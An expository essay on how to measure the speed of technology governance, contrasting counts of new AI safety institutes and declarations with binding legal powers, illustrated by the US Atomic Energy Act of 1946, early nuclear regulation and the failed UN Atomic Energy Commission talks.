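# Counting new institutions or weighing their legal powers: two ways to judge how fast governance arrives

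## The two measures and the argument that depends on them

Governance speed is how quickly governments respond to a technology they regard as dangerous. People measure it in two ways. Some count new institutes, summits, declarations and pledges, and note the date of each. Others look at what a public body has the legal power to require, inspect, forbid and punish, and when those powers take effect. A country can look fast by the first measure and slow by the second in the same year.

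One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) depends on which measure is used. Some people hold that the risks of AI are manageable because institutions appeared within months, whereas nuclear control took decades. The dates lend this some support. ChatGPT, which brought AI to wide public attention, came out in late 2022, and a year later the UK and the US announced government institutes for AI safety. After the Second World War, states needed over a decade to build the first international nuclear authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of 1957, as the historian Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* Opponents reply that the new AI institutions cannot compel anyone. *Safety first?* (2024), an essay from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that AI safety institutes have no legal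 power to block a model's release or attach conditions to it.

The comparison is loose in one respect, because it sets national AI bodies beside an international nuclear one, the IAEA. The United States had a national nuclear body with sweeping legal powers, the Atomic Energy Commission, by 1946. Even the IAEA came twelve years after Hiroshima, rather than several decades.

Scholars also disagree about whether AI should be compared with nuclear technology at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Röhrlich adds that states never adopted the most foolproof nuclear instruments, only those they could agree on. Hatz replies that a comparison can teach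 something even where the two cases differ. The differences matter less for comparing speed than for a plan to copy the IAEA, because founding dates and statutory powers are on record for both technologies. They matter more for judging what a given power can achieve, since a right to inspect a uranium plant and a right to inspect an AI model may yield very different amounts of knowledge.

### AI safety institutes and frontier models

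A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Which models qualify therefore changes as new ones are released, and the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that there is no agreed way to measure this. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests such models and studies their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three, in the UK, the US and Japan, as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and "No regulatory powers". They mainly evaluate models by giving them tasks in areas such as hacking or biology and recording what they can do. The European Union's AI Office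 does similar testing but is also a regulator. It can request information from companies and apply sanctions, as the essay *AI Safety Institutes*, published on an OECD website, explains.

### The count of founded bodies

The count of founded bodies measures how fast governance arrives. It tallies institutes, summits, declarations and pledges by the date they appear, and gives each the same weight. The count is easy to make because announcements are public and a researcher can date them without reading a statute.

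The tally still depends on the counter's decisions. For 2024, Araujo and colleagues give a total of three institutes if one counts only the original British type, or seven jurisdictions if one includes bodies with similar roles under other names. *AI Safety Institutes* lists five countries. Singapore's entry was an existing centre with a new designation. Araujo and colleagues left out a Chinese network of safety organisations because the government seemed to have little part in it. Britain's institute had two earlier names in 2023, so a careless counter could record one organisation three times.

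A larger difficulty is that nearly all the international AI instruments are soft law, meaning declarations, codes and guidelines that state expectations without legal force. The legal survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts these instruments by force and finds only one that is binding. In a related gap, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that widely used inventories of national policy often record which instruments a country has, but not which duties they impose, on whom, or with what legal force.

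### Binding authority and its checklist

Binding authority is the legal power to require or forbid conduct, backed by a penalty or a court order. One measures how much of it a body has by reading the law and checking six items.

| Item | Question about the law | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory information | Must a company answer questions, report events or hand over records on demand? | The company chooses to publish a report |
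| Compulsory access | May officials inspect a site, material, document or AI model without the owner's agreement? | The company invites testers and may withdraw the invitation |
| Prior permission | Must a company obtain approval before it builds or releases something? | The company gives notice and may then proceed |
| Power to stop or recall | Can the body, or a court at its request, halt an activity or withdraw a product? | The body publishes a warning |
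| Penalties | Can the body or a court fine or prosecute those who break a duty? | The company suffers bad publicity |
| Who is covered | Which companies, models and activities fall under these powers? | The law binds users of a model but not its developer |

Information and access need separate lines because a law can grant one without the other. The US Defense Production Act, for example, gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Its information power covers testimony and the inspection of "books, records and properties", according to an analysis in Lawfare, but compelled disclosure of an AI model does not fit neatly into any authority in the Act. Access also comes in degrees. A tester with black-box access sends prompts to a model and reads the answers, while one with white-box access can examine the model's internal workings. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants companies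 to open their training data as well, arguing that without it a tester can hardly judge whether a model has unforeseen abilities.

The checklist counts only legal rights, but governments can have access that no law guarantees. In 2026, five leading AI companies were giving the US government access to models before release, under an arrangement that The Next Web describes as voluntary and without legal basis. Officials learn things from such an arrangement that they would otherwise not know, but it scores zero on the checklist because a company can withdraw without breaking the law.

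Prior permission is the most demanding item. The Ada Lovelace Institute models it on medicines regulation, where a regulator has the final say on whether a drug reaches the market, and argues that testing is only meaningful with this kind of approval power. The argument holds in the harder case, where the tester thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, because without a legal power the developer's view prevails. It goes too far as a general claim, because a test can also reveal a flaw that the developer is glad to repair.

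The last item, coverage, can make all the others ineffective. A regulator may have every power on the list, but if it can use them only on hospitals that buy AI systems, it cannot act against the company that trains the underlying model. Schwab and colleagues found this pattern widely outside the European Union, with duties falling mostly on deployers, purchasers and platforms.

### Founding date, in-force date and first use

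Each measure needs dates, and there are three kinds. The founding date is the day a government announces a body or legally creates it. The in-force date is the day someone can first use a legal power. First use is the first recorded time a body exercised a legal power.

People who count new institutions use founding dates. An institute without legal powers has a founding date but no in-force date. A law's in-force date can mislead, because lawyers say a statute has "entered into force" even when some of its powers have not yet begun. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties and powers begin on several later dates. A measure of binding authority therefore has to use the date each power begins.

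First use is harder to interpret. A regulator that has never fined anyone may be idle or short of staff, or it may face companies that obey because they expect a fine. A long gap between the in-force date and first use is a reason to look closer, but it proves nothing by itself. An early first use is better evidence because it shows that officials had the means and the will to act.

### A worked example

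Suppose two countries respond to the same new AI models. In year 1, country A founds three institutes and signs two international declarations. Country B founds no institutions, but in October its parliament passes a law that lets an existing consumer-safety agency demand documents from AI developers and halt the release of a model, with fines for those who disobey. The law gives companies time to prepare, so the powers begin in January of year 3. The agency first demands test records that June.

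| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Count of founded bodies, end of year 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Legal powers in use or ready for use, end of year 1 | None | None |
| Count of founded bodies, end of year 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Legal powers in use or ready for use, end of year 3 | None | Compulsory information, power to stop, penalties |
| In-force date | None | January, year 3 |
| First use | None | June, year 3 |

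Country A leads five to zero throughout on the count of founded bodies. Including statutes would give country B one point, and A would still lead easily. On binding authority, the two countries tie for the first two years because neither can compel anyone. B leads from January of year 3, so the two measures rank the countries in opposite orders only from then on.

B's lead has limits too. Its agency cannot compel access, so it must rely on the documents that companies hand over, and no company needs permission before a release. Neither measure accounts for expertise. A's institutes may employ people who know how to test a model, while B's officials may not understand the records they receive.

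### Legalization and policy intensity

Political scientists met the same problem in other fields and built tools for it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), the standard reference for international agreements, divides an institution's legal character into obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means that a rule legally binds states or other actors. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, authorizes or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water binds its parties in quite precise terms but delegates almost no authority.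 The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on security, was moderately precise, but its signatories stated explicitly that it did not bind them.

Under this scheme, a summit declaration on AI has low obligation, even if its wording is exact. An AI safety institute without regulatory powers has some delegation because it has staff and tasks, but no rule binds the companies whose models it studies.

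Abbott and colleagues define legalization by the character of rules and procedures, not by how strict the rules are, whether they are followed or what effect they have. A binding rule can therefore demand very little. A precise rule can also restrain people less than a vague one. Drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour, for example, may go slower under a sign that reads "drive slowly" than under a limit of 55. Abbott and colleagues also do not claim that harder law is better. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, two of the five, Abbott and Snidal (2000), argue that softer arrangements have their own advantages and that states, firms and activists often prefer them.

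Binding authority is a narrower idea than legalization because it requires a penalty or a court order. Abbott and colleagues rejected enforcement by a coercive sovereign as their criterion of law because almost no international institution would meet it. The strict test suits national laws on companies, where courts and fines are available. Applied to treaties, it would classify a detailed inspection system the same way as an empty promise, so the separate checklist items are more informative there than an overall verdict.

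For national policy, the corresponding distinction is between density, the number of policies, and intensity, their content. *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) combines the two in an index. An earlier manuscript of the article, a chapter of Schaffrin's dissertation *Policy Change* (2013), describes the method. The researchers collected 175 policy instruments on energy supply in Austria, Germany and the UK from 1998 to 2010. They scored each from 0 to 1 on six features: objectives, scope, integration with other policies, budget, implementation and monitoring. An instrument's score is the average of the features that apply to it, and a country's score for a year is the sum of its instruments' scores.

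Compared with the weighted index, a simple count overstated Austria's progress. Britain had more instruments than Germany, but from 2002 the two countries had equal weighted output, so the average German instrument carried more weight. The index also correlated better with cuts in emissions, at 0.34 against 0.15 to 0.21 for the alternatives, including the simple count. That correlation is modest and comes from three countries, and the researchers did the scoring themselves, settling disagreements by discussion. The result is some evidence, from a field far from AI, that considering instruments' content adds information to a count.

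Intensity differs from legal force, however. In the scoring rules Schaffrin prints, sanctions supply a quarter of the points for implementation, which is one of six features. When all six apply, sanctions add about 4 per cent of the maximum to an instrument's score. A voluntary agreement between the German government and industry scored 0.66 on objectives. Because the index is a sum, several weak instruments can also outscore one strong law. Five instruments at 0.2 each total 1.0, more than a single law at 0.8. The six-item checklist avoids this because it reports each power separately, without a total.

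### The case for counting, and the replies to it

The count still has some value. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI risk, gave the best defence of it in November 2023. He observed that many stories about AI catastrophe assume society will ignore the danger. Yet within the past year there had been the Bletchley summit, an executive order on AI from President Biden, hearings in Congress and a public warning about extinction from leading scientists, all while AI had barely affected the economy. If governments acted this early in response to so little harm, they would probably do more as the harm and the evidence grew.

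Barnett expected rules to become stricter and wider in scope as AI entered more of life, but expressly did not claim that the policies of 2023 were sufficient. Barnett reasoned that people think ahead and consult experts, that the abilities of AI would grow visibly over years, and that nobody needs special persuasion to care about survival. Barnett also made a forecast about the content of binding rules that others could check, giving a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Barnett therefore treated the early founding of institutions as a sign that binding rules would later come into force. The practical advice that followed was to worry less about whether regulation would come and more about whether it would be well designed.

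Readers who replied to the post disputed that inference. One objected that the Bletchley Declaration was vague, written to win applause, and barely touched on the problem of controlling AI. Others doubted that governments which had the general direction right would also get the technical details right, especially for tests of deception, for which researchers themselves lacked good methods. Another expected profitable companies to capture their regulators, as oil and tobacco firms had done for decades.

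The most searching reply concerned the causes of the moves of 2023. Several readers argued that campaigners and researchers worried about AI risk had put great effort into them, and that without that effort the year would have looked very different. If so, the early count reflects the efforts of a small movement, and the trend could stall when the movement tires or its opponents organise. Barnett thought the timing suggested that impressive new language models were the main cause. Another participant tested the readers' claim against China and the EU. China had regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, although worry about AI catastrophe had less influence there, and the EU had drafted its AI Act before such worry was widespread. The same participant conceded that the campaigners had influenced key parts of Biden's order. The Chinese and European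 cases show that governments will regulate AI without pressure from people who fear catastrophe, but they are weaker evidence that governments will regulate catastrophic risk, which was only part of what those early rules addressed.

A year later the trajectory looked less secure. Leicht (2024), in *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, judged that the opening for policy had been too small for campaigners' ambitions, and saw "outright failures and precarious achievements". Leicht's first example of failure was SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. That verdict, too, reflected a single moment. In 2025 California enacted a different law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, which attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", as Schwab and colleagues report.

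## The US Atomic Energy Commission of 1946

The United States Atomic Energy Commission was the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme from 1947 until 1975. It made the country's nuclear weapons, owned the plants that produced material for them, and decided what anyone else in the country could do with that material. Congress created it in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* and gave it every kind of power on the checklist for binding authority. The same Act adds only one agency to the count of founded bodies, or four bodies if the count includes the two advisory committees and the congressional committee attached to it.

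### From Hiroshima to the takeover

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act just under a year later, on 1 August 1946. On 1 January 1947 the Commission took over the plants, laboratories and bombs of the Manhattan Project, the wartime Army programme that had built the first nuclear weapons.

An argument about who should hold the new powers took up much of that year. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to draft. Representative Andrew May allowed one day of hearings on it. Scientists from the Manhattan Project then went to Washington to protest because they feared that military officers would end up running nuclear research, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon sponsored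 a replacement bill with five civilian commissioners. The government monopoly had broad support. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early American nuclear regulation, note that some of the most conservative politicians in Congress championed it, although they had opposed big government throughout their careers.

Most of the Act's powers applied as soon as it took effect, but the ban on holding fissionable material without permission began sixty days later, at about the end of September 1946. Appointing the commissioners took longer. Truman did not complete his list until late October, and the Senate confirmed them only in April 1947, after a bitter debate about the chairman, David Lilienthal. Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, that in the first months the commissioners were fully responsible for the programme in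 law but had "at best an uncertain mandate for leadership". Even with that delay, a working agency held binding authority about twenty months after Hiroshima.

### The powers, section by section

The Act distinguished fissionable material from source material. Fissionable material meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission judged able to release large amounts of energy through a nuclear chain reaction. Source material meant ordinary uranium and thorium, from which fissionable material comes.

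Section 4 made the Commission the exclusive owner of all facilities that produced fissionable material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone else who owned a production plant, or produced the material without authority, committed a crime. Section 4(e) also required a licence to make, transfer or acquire production equipment, and section 18 extended this to important components designed for it.

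Section 5 gave the Commission title to all fissionable material in the United States, with compensation for previous owners. A hospital or university could hold some with the Commission's permission, but could not own it. The rules for source material were looser. Private people could still prospect for and mine uranium, but once it was out of the ground they needed a licence to transfer, receive or export more than a trivial quantity. The Commission could demand reports on such material, inspect land for deposits without the owner's consent, and take ore or land by compulsory purchase.

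Section 7 required a licence for any use of fissionable material or atomic energy, apart from research, medical therapy and the Commission's own military work. Before it licensed an industrial use, the Commission had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects, and then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. No licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material, even as a by-product. This excluded private nuclear power in practice, because an ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the present regulator, writes in a short history that the 1946 law did not allow private, commercial use.

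Section 10(b) controlled "restricted data", which it defined as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. The definition covered private discoveries as well as government secrets, so a physicist who worked out an enrichment method alone at home would also possess restricted data.

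The Act also helped the Commission find out what people were doing. Under section 10(c), it could require reports and records from nuclear researchers and licence holders, and inspect their work. Congress directed it to make frequent inspections of laboratories that produced fissionable material. Section 12 let the Commission set safety standards and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Witnesses could not refuse by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination, but those who claimed it received immunity from prosecution.

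The Act set severe criminal penalties, and the Commission could also stop an activity before any harm occurred. Under section 16(c) it could ask a court for an injunction against someone who had broken the Act or was about to. It could also revoke a licence, and it had to recall fissionable material from any holder who ignored its safety standards.

| Offence | Ordinary maximum | Maximum with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
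|---|---|---|
| Owning a production plant, acquiring its equipment, producing or holding fissionable material, or making atomic weapons, all without authority (section 16(a)) | 5 years in prison and a $10,000 fine | Death |
| Breaking most other rules, such as trading uranium without a licence or withholding a required report (section 16(b)) | 2 years and $5,000 | 20 years and $20,000 |
| Passing on restricted data (section 10(b)) | 10 years and $10,000, if the person had reason to believe that the data would be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Death, if the person meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it; otherwise 20 years and $20,000 |

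The secrecy rule was narrower than the definition of restricted data suggests. Disclosing such data was an offence under section 10(b) only if the person intended harm or had reason to expect harm or foreign advantage.

### A firm that wants to enrich uranium in 1947

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium 235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. The government's plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, forced uranium gas through hundreds of porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium 235 are slightly lighter and pass through a little more often, so each barrier enriches the gas slightly. If a chemical company wanted to build a similar plant with its own money, the Act would apply at every step.

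1. To receive uranium from a mine or a dealer, the firm needs a licence under section 5(b). The Commission must refuse if it thinks that the transfer would harm national defence.
2. To buy or build enrichment equipment, the firm needs another licence, under section 4(e).
3. To own and run the plant is a crime under section 4(b), and no licence can change that. If the firm starts building anyway, the Commission can ask a court to stop the work before the plant has produced anything.
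4. Any enriched uranium that the firm did make would belong to the Commission. The Act promises payment to people who produce fissionable material lawfully in privately funded research, but not to an illegal producer.
5. If the firm's engineers invent a better method, section 11 requires them to report it to the Commission within sixty days, unless they describe it in a patent application by then. A patent would give them no rights over its use in enrichment, although they could apply for an award.
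6. The firm cannot move the project to Canada, because section 5(a)(3) forbids any person to take part in producing fissionable material abroad, directly or indirectly.

The firm has two legal options. It can enrich very small amounts in a research laboratory, under frequent inspection, and give up ownership of the product. Or it can become a contractor and run a government plant, as the Union Carbide and Carbon Chemicals Company did at Oak Ridge. A contractor had to report to the Commission, accept frequent inspections, follow its safety and security rules, and get permission to subcontract. It also had to keep its employees away from restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated their character and loyalty and the Commission had cleared them.

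The Monsanto Chemical Company tested these limits in 1950, when Charles Thomas offered to design, build and run nuclear power stations at the company's expense and sell the plutonium they produced to the government. The Commission wanted more plutonium for weapons, but according to Mazuzan and Walker, the programme it announced in January 1951 only let selected firms study existing reactor data and submit reports. When the Commission approved a demonstration power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1953, it kept ownership of the reactor, while the local electricity company owned the turbines.

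Legal control over private firms was therefore about as complete as it could be. After resigning as chairman, Lilienthal complained in a 1950 magazine article that no industrial monopoly in the Soviet Union belonged more completely to the state than the American atomic industry did.

### Authority over others and over itself

Most of the Act's prohibitions and licence requirements apply to a "person". Section 18(c) defines the word to include individuals, companies, universities, other federal agencies and even foreign governments. It excludes the Commission, and its officers and employees when they carry out authorised functions.

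Congress had to make some exception for the Commission, which would otherwise have broken the law by owning its own plants. But Congress did not give the Commission an outside safety regulator. The Commission needed no licence to build or run a reactor, and it wrote the safety standards for its own programme.

The president and Congress did supervise the Commission in some ways. The president had to decide each year how much fissionable material it would produce, and had to renew consent for weapons production at least once a year. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, could subpoena witnesses, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". These checks covered output and policy, but they did not provide inspectors who could enter a reactor building and order a shutdown.

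The Act gave the Commission ample authority over its contractors, who did most of the work. Hewlett and Duncan report that when the Commission took over the Manhattan Project, the programme had about 38,000 contractor employees, some 4,000 civilian government employees and 2,000 military personnel. Contractors counted as persons under the Act, and their contracts required them to obey safety rules. The weakness was in decisions where the Commission itself had to weigh safety against its production goals.

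In June 1947 the Commission set up its main safety body, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a group of outside experts under the physicist Edward Teller. The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show how they would prevent it. Members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. From 1951 the Commission also required a written report on the hazards of each new reactor, covering matters such as earthquakes, drainage, weather and the surrounding population.

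The committee could only give advice. The Commission did not consult it on how to balance safety against the needs of the wider programme, because the commissioners believed they could not delegate that choice. Teller recalled that the committee was about as popular as a traffic cop, and that friends called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention".

Advice still had considerable influence. Mazuzan and Walker describe the committee's successor, which kept the same standards, as highly influential in all areas of reactor safety. In 1955 the Commission's general counsel credited those strict standards with an "extraordinary reactor safety record". The agency was praising itself, but the praise fits the historians' judgement. An agency with able advisers can supervise itself effectively, at least while their advice does not conflict too sharply with what it wants.

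The Commission both ran nuclear weapons tests and judged their safety, and these roles could conflict. On 19 May 1953 a test in Nevada spread radioactive particles more than a hundred miles. The Commission told residents of St George, Utah, to stay indoors, but insisted that the radiation was too weak to harm anyone. Sheep farmers in southern Utah then reported unusually heavy losses. The Commission investigated and announced in January 1954 that radiation had not caused the deaths. It did not mention that some of the scientists who worked on the inquiry were uncertain about this conclusion. Their uncertainty does not prove that fallout killed the sheep, but the public had reason to know about it.

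Self-regulation lasted for decades in the weapons complex. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that the Department of Energy and its predecessors have had legal authority to regulate their own nuclear safety since 1946. In *Department of Energy* (1998), the GAO repeated its long-standing criticism of weaknesses in how they did it. The Commission did not last as long. A later law made it responsible for both promoting and regulating private nuclear power, and that conflict led Congress to abolish it in the 1970s.

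### The uranium mines

The Commission also lacked clear power over conditions in private mines, even though it was the sole buyer of American uranium. Section 12 let it set safety standards for fissionable material and the radioactive by-products of making it, but did not mention uranium ore. Licensing began only once ore had left the ground.

Uranium gives off radon, a radioactive gas whose decay products lodge in the lungs and can cause cancer. From 1950 the US Public Health Service measured radon in mines on the Colorado Plateau. It calculated a safe limit of 100 micromicrocuries per litre of air, but the median in 48 mines was 3,100. The Commission helped to pay for the study, but its director of raw materials worried that press stories about the danger might reduce production. By 1960 lung cancer and related tumours had caused five of 44 deaths among miners with more than three years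 underground, almost five times the rate for men in the surrounding states. Five deaths are a small number, but the result agreed with much older evidence from European mines, where lung cancer had killed a large share of the workers.

In 1958 the surgeon general suggested that the Commission use its position as the only buyer to make mines meet state health standards. The Commission's general counsel replied that its authority to regulate private mines was "very doubtful". The Commission did have clear authority over a small group of mines on federal land that it leased to private operators. Inspectors who visited seventeen of them from July 1959 found only three within the limit for radon's decay products. The Commission then insisted on better ventilation. By June 1960 three of the seventeen had closed because their ore had run out, and eight of the other fourteen met the limit. In Colorado,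 where the state was responsible for safety, over half of the mines still exceeded the limit that spring.

The comparison is rough, since the leased mines produced only about 1.3 per cent of the country's uranium, but it suggests that the law's coverage made a difference. The agency had the same knowledge of the danger in both cases, yet it brought about quick improvements where it had a right to insist on them and did little where it thought it had no such right.

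### The growth of the stockpile

In Section 1 of the Act, Congress stated that nuclear energy should improve public welfare, raise living standards and promote world peace. But it ranked all of these goals below "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security", which for the Commission meant making bombs.

On 3 April 1947 the commissioners gave Truman a written report that described the supply of bombs as "very small". The report had a blank for the number, which Lilienthal told him aloud. Hewlett and Duncan write that Truman was visibly shocked. None of the bombs was ready for use, because the civilian teams that had assembled them had broken up and the military had not finished training replacements.

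The government kept most of the later stockpile figures secret for decades. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official series. Gartner's table in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of historical statistics, gives higher figures for every year.

| Year | Weapons, Department of Energy | Total explosive yield in megatons, Department of Energy | Weapons, Gartner |
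|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 640 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 1,005 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 1,436 |

A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. In the official figures, the number of weapons rose 90-fold in six years, and their total yield rose 280-fold. Gartner's numbers imply a 45-fold increase in weapons, which is still very large.

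The strict controls on everyone else did not slow this growth. They probably helped it, because the state monopoly reserved scarce uranium and trained staff for the weapons programme. The expert advisers had no power to stop an expansion. After the first Soviet test, Commissioner Lewis Strauss pressed for a hydrogen bomb. Fellow commissioners and the scientists on the General Advisory Committee opposed him, but Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead.

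Civilian control did restrain the state in one respect. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in a historical reference collection, Truman's government feared that the armed forces might use nuclear weapons prematurely, so the Commission kept custody of almost the entire stockpile while he was president. The Act allowed this but did not require it, since the president could order the Commission to deliver weapons to the military at any time. Under Eisenhower, the armed forces began to take custody of most of the weapons.

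How strong the Act was therefore depends on whose conduct one wants to govern. Anyone who feared private bomb-making or careless industrial use would call it very strong, but it offered much less to someone who feared an arms race or the government's own accidents. Readers using the checklist for binding authority can miss this difference unless they count the government under its last item, who is covered.

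### How far the Act achieved its purpose

A defender of the Act can reply that this criticism judges it by a goal that Congress did not set. The Act made defence its first priority, and many of its supporters wanted a growing stockpile. Congress wrote the controls to keep nuclear materials and knowledge out of private and foreign hands. On this view, the controls should be judged by how well they did that.

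The Commission's legal powers prevented almost all private ownership in the nuclear industry. Until Congress opened the industry in 1954, companies could produce fissionable material on a large scale only in the Commission's plants and under its contracts. These powers did less to keep knowledge out of private hands, because the Commission depended on firms such as General Electric and Union Carbide, whose employees learned how to run its reactors and enrichment plants. It controlled that knowledge through security clearances and the threat of prison.

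The record against foreign governments is much weaker. Spies helped the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb in August 1949, three years after Truman signed the Act. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed account of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design.

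Much of this damage came too early for the Act to prevent it. In the best-known prosecution for atomic espionage, the government charged Julius and Ethel Rosenberg under the Espionage Act of 1917. In a late appeal in 1953, lawyers argued that the Rosenbergs' death sentences were invalid because the 1946 Act allowed execution only when a jury recommended it. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the new law had not displaced the old one and noting that the central acts in the case dated from 1944 and 1945.

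It would be unfair to treat the wartime leaks as a failure of the 1946 controls, but if the most valuable secrets had already leaked, severe penalties for revealing them could achieve less than Congress hoped. Fuchs also continued to pass information after he returned to Britain in 1946, beyond the practical reach of the Commission's inspectors. The Act may have delayed other countries by denying them American material and later technical work, but we cannot measure that delay directly from the speed of the Soviet programme, because nobody can observe how the programme would have gone without the Act.

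Britain is a useful second case because it was an ally that had worked on the wartime project and did not need espionage to gain access. The Act ended most of that cooperation. Section 10(a) barred exchanging information on industrial uses with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and section 5 prohibited the Commission from supplying fissionable material to foreign governments. Britain built its own plants and tested a bomb in October 1952.

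The Commission's authority largely ended at the US border, apart from rules such as the ban on helping to produce fissionable material abroad. The Act's definition of "person" included foreign governments, but an American court could not enforce the Act in Moscow. Nor did the Commission control its main source of uranium, the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. It had to buy the ore, and in 1946 British pressure had forced American officials to accept an equal split of the supply, although they argued that their plants might have to shut down for lack of it. Controlling mines, plants and scientists in other countries would require an agreement between governments, which the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission was already trying to negotiate when Truman signed the Act.

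## International nuclear bodies, 1946 to 1958

The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, six months before Truman signed the Act creating the US Atomic Energy Commission. The UN commission had none of the US agency's powers and could only study nuclear control and propose it to governments. International bodies with some authority of their own came more than a decade later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), open to countries worldwide, began in July 1957, and Euratom, the nuclear community of six Western European states, followed in January 1958.

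### The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission

Governments agreed on the Commission quickly. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada suggested that the UN take up atomic energy, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in Moscow the next month. Fischer writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the Soviets insisted that the new body work under the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Fischer had helped negotiate the IAEA's founding Statute and then worked at the agency for over twenty years.

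The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that 47 of the 51 members voted for the Commission and the other four did not vote. According to an account of the session held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet delegate called it "the first important act" of the UN's joint efforts for peace.

In the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly gave a seat on the Commission to every state on the Security Council and to Canada. It asked the Commission to work "with the utmost despatch" and report to the Security Council with proposals on four subjects: sharing basic science, keeping atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons, and inspecting countries to protect those that kept the rules. The Commission had none of the powers on the checklist for binding authority and could not even demand information from its members.

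The United States wanted the UN Atomic Energy Commission to design a powerful body. In March 1946 an American committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and by David Lilienthal had concluded that inspection alone could not make the world safe while national governments ran their own nuclear plants. It proposed an international authority that would own or operate every plant capable of making weapons material, and would license and inspect the rest. In June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of this plan to the Commission, adding that the authority must be able to impose "condign punishments" on violators without any country being able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

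Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer on 19 June. He proposed that countries first sign a convention outlawing nuclear weapons and destroy any they had within three months of its taking effect. The Commission would turn to controls only after that. The dispute was therefore largely about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and plants to outsiders while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs.

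At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report along Baruch's lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote changed nothing, because the Commission could only send its report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered a system of reports and inspections for national nuclear programmes. The United States and its allies rejected it as too weak. Fischer points out that the proposal resembled the system states accepted about twenty years later in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. By 1948 the UN Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that its work no longer had a purpose. It stopped meeting at the end of 1949, after 200 sessions, and the General Assembly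 dissolved it in January 1952.

More legal power for the Commission would probably not have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and Fischer doubts that he, or many other rulers, would ever have transferred so much authority to an international body. The studies that Hatz reviews also give causes on the American side. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and another adds excessive secrecy and domestic politics. That second study also describes 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which governments seriously considered radical ideas. If so, the Commission's quick founding reflected real interest in control but gave little indication of whether the powers could agree on terms.

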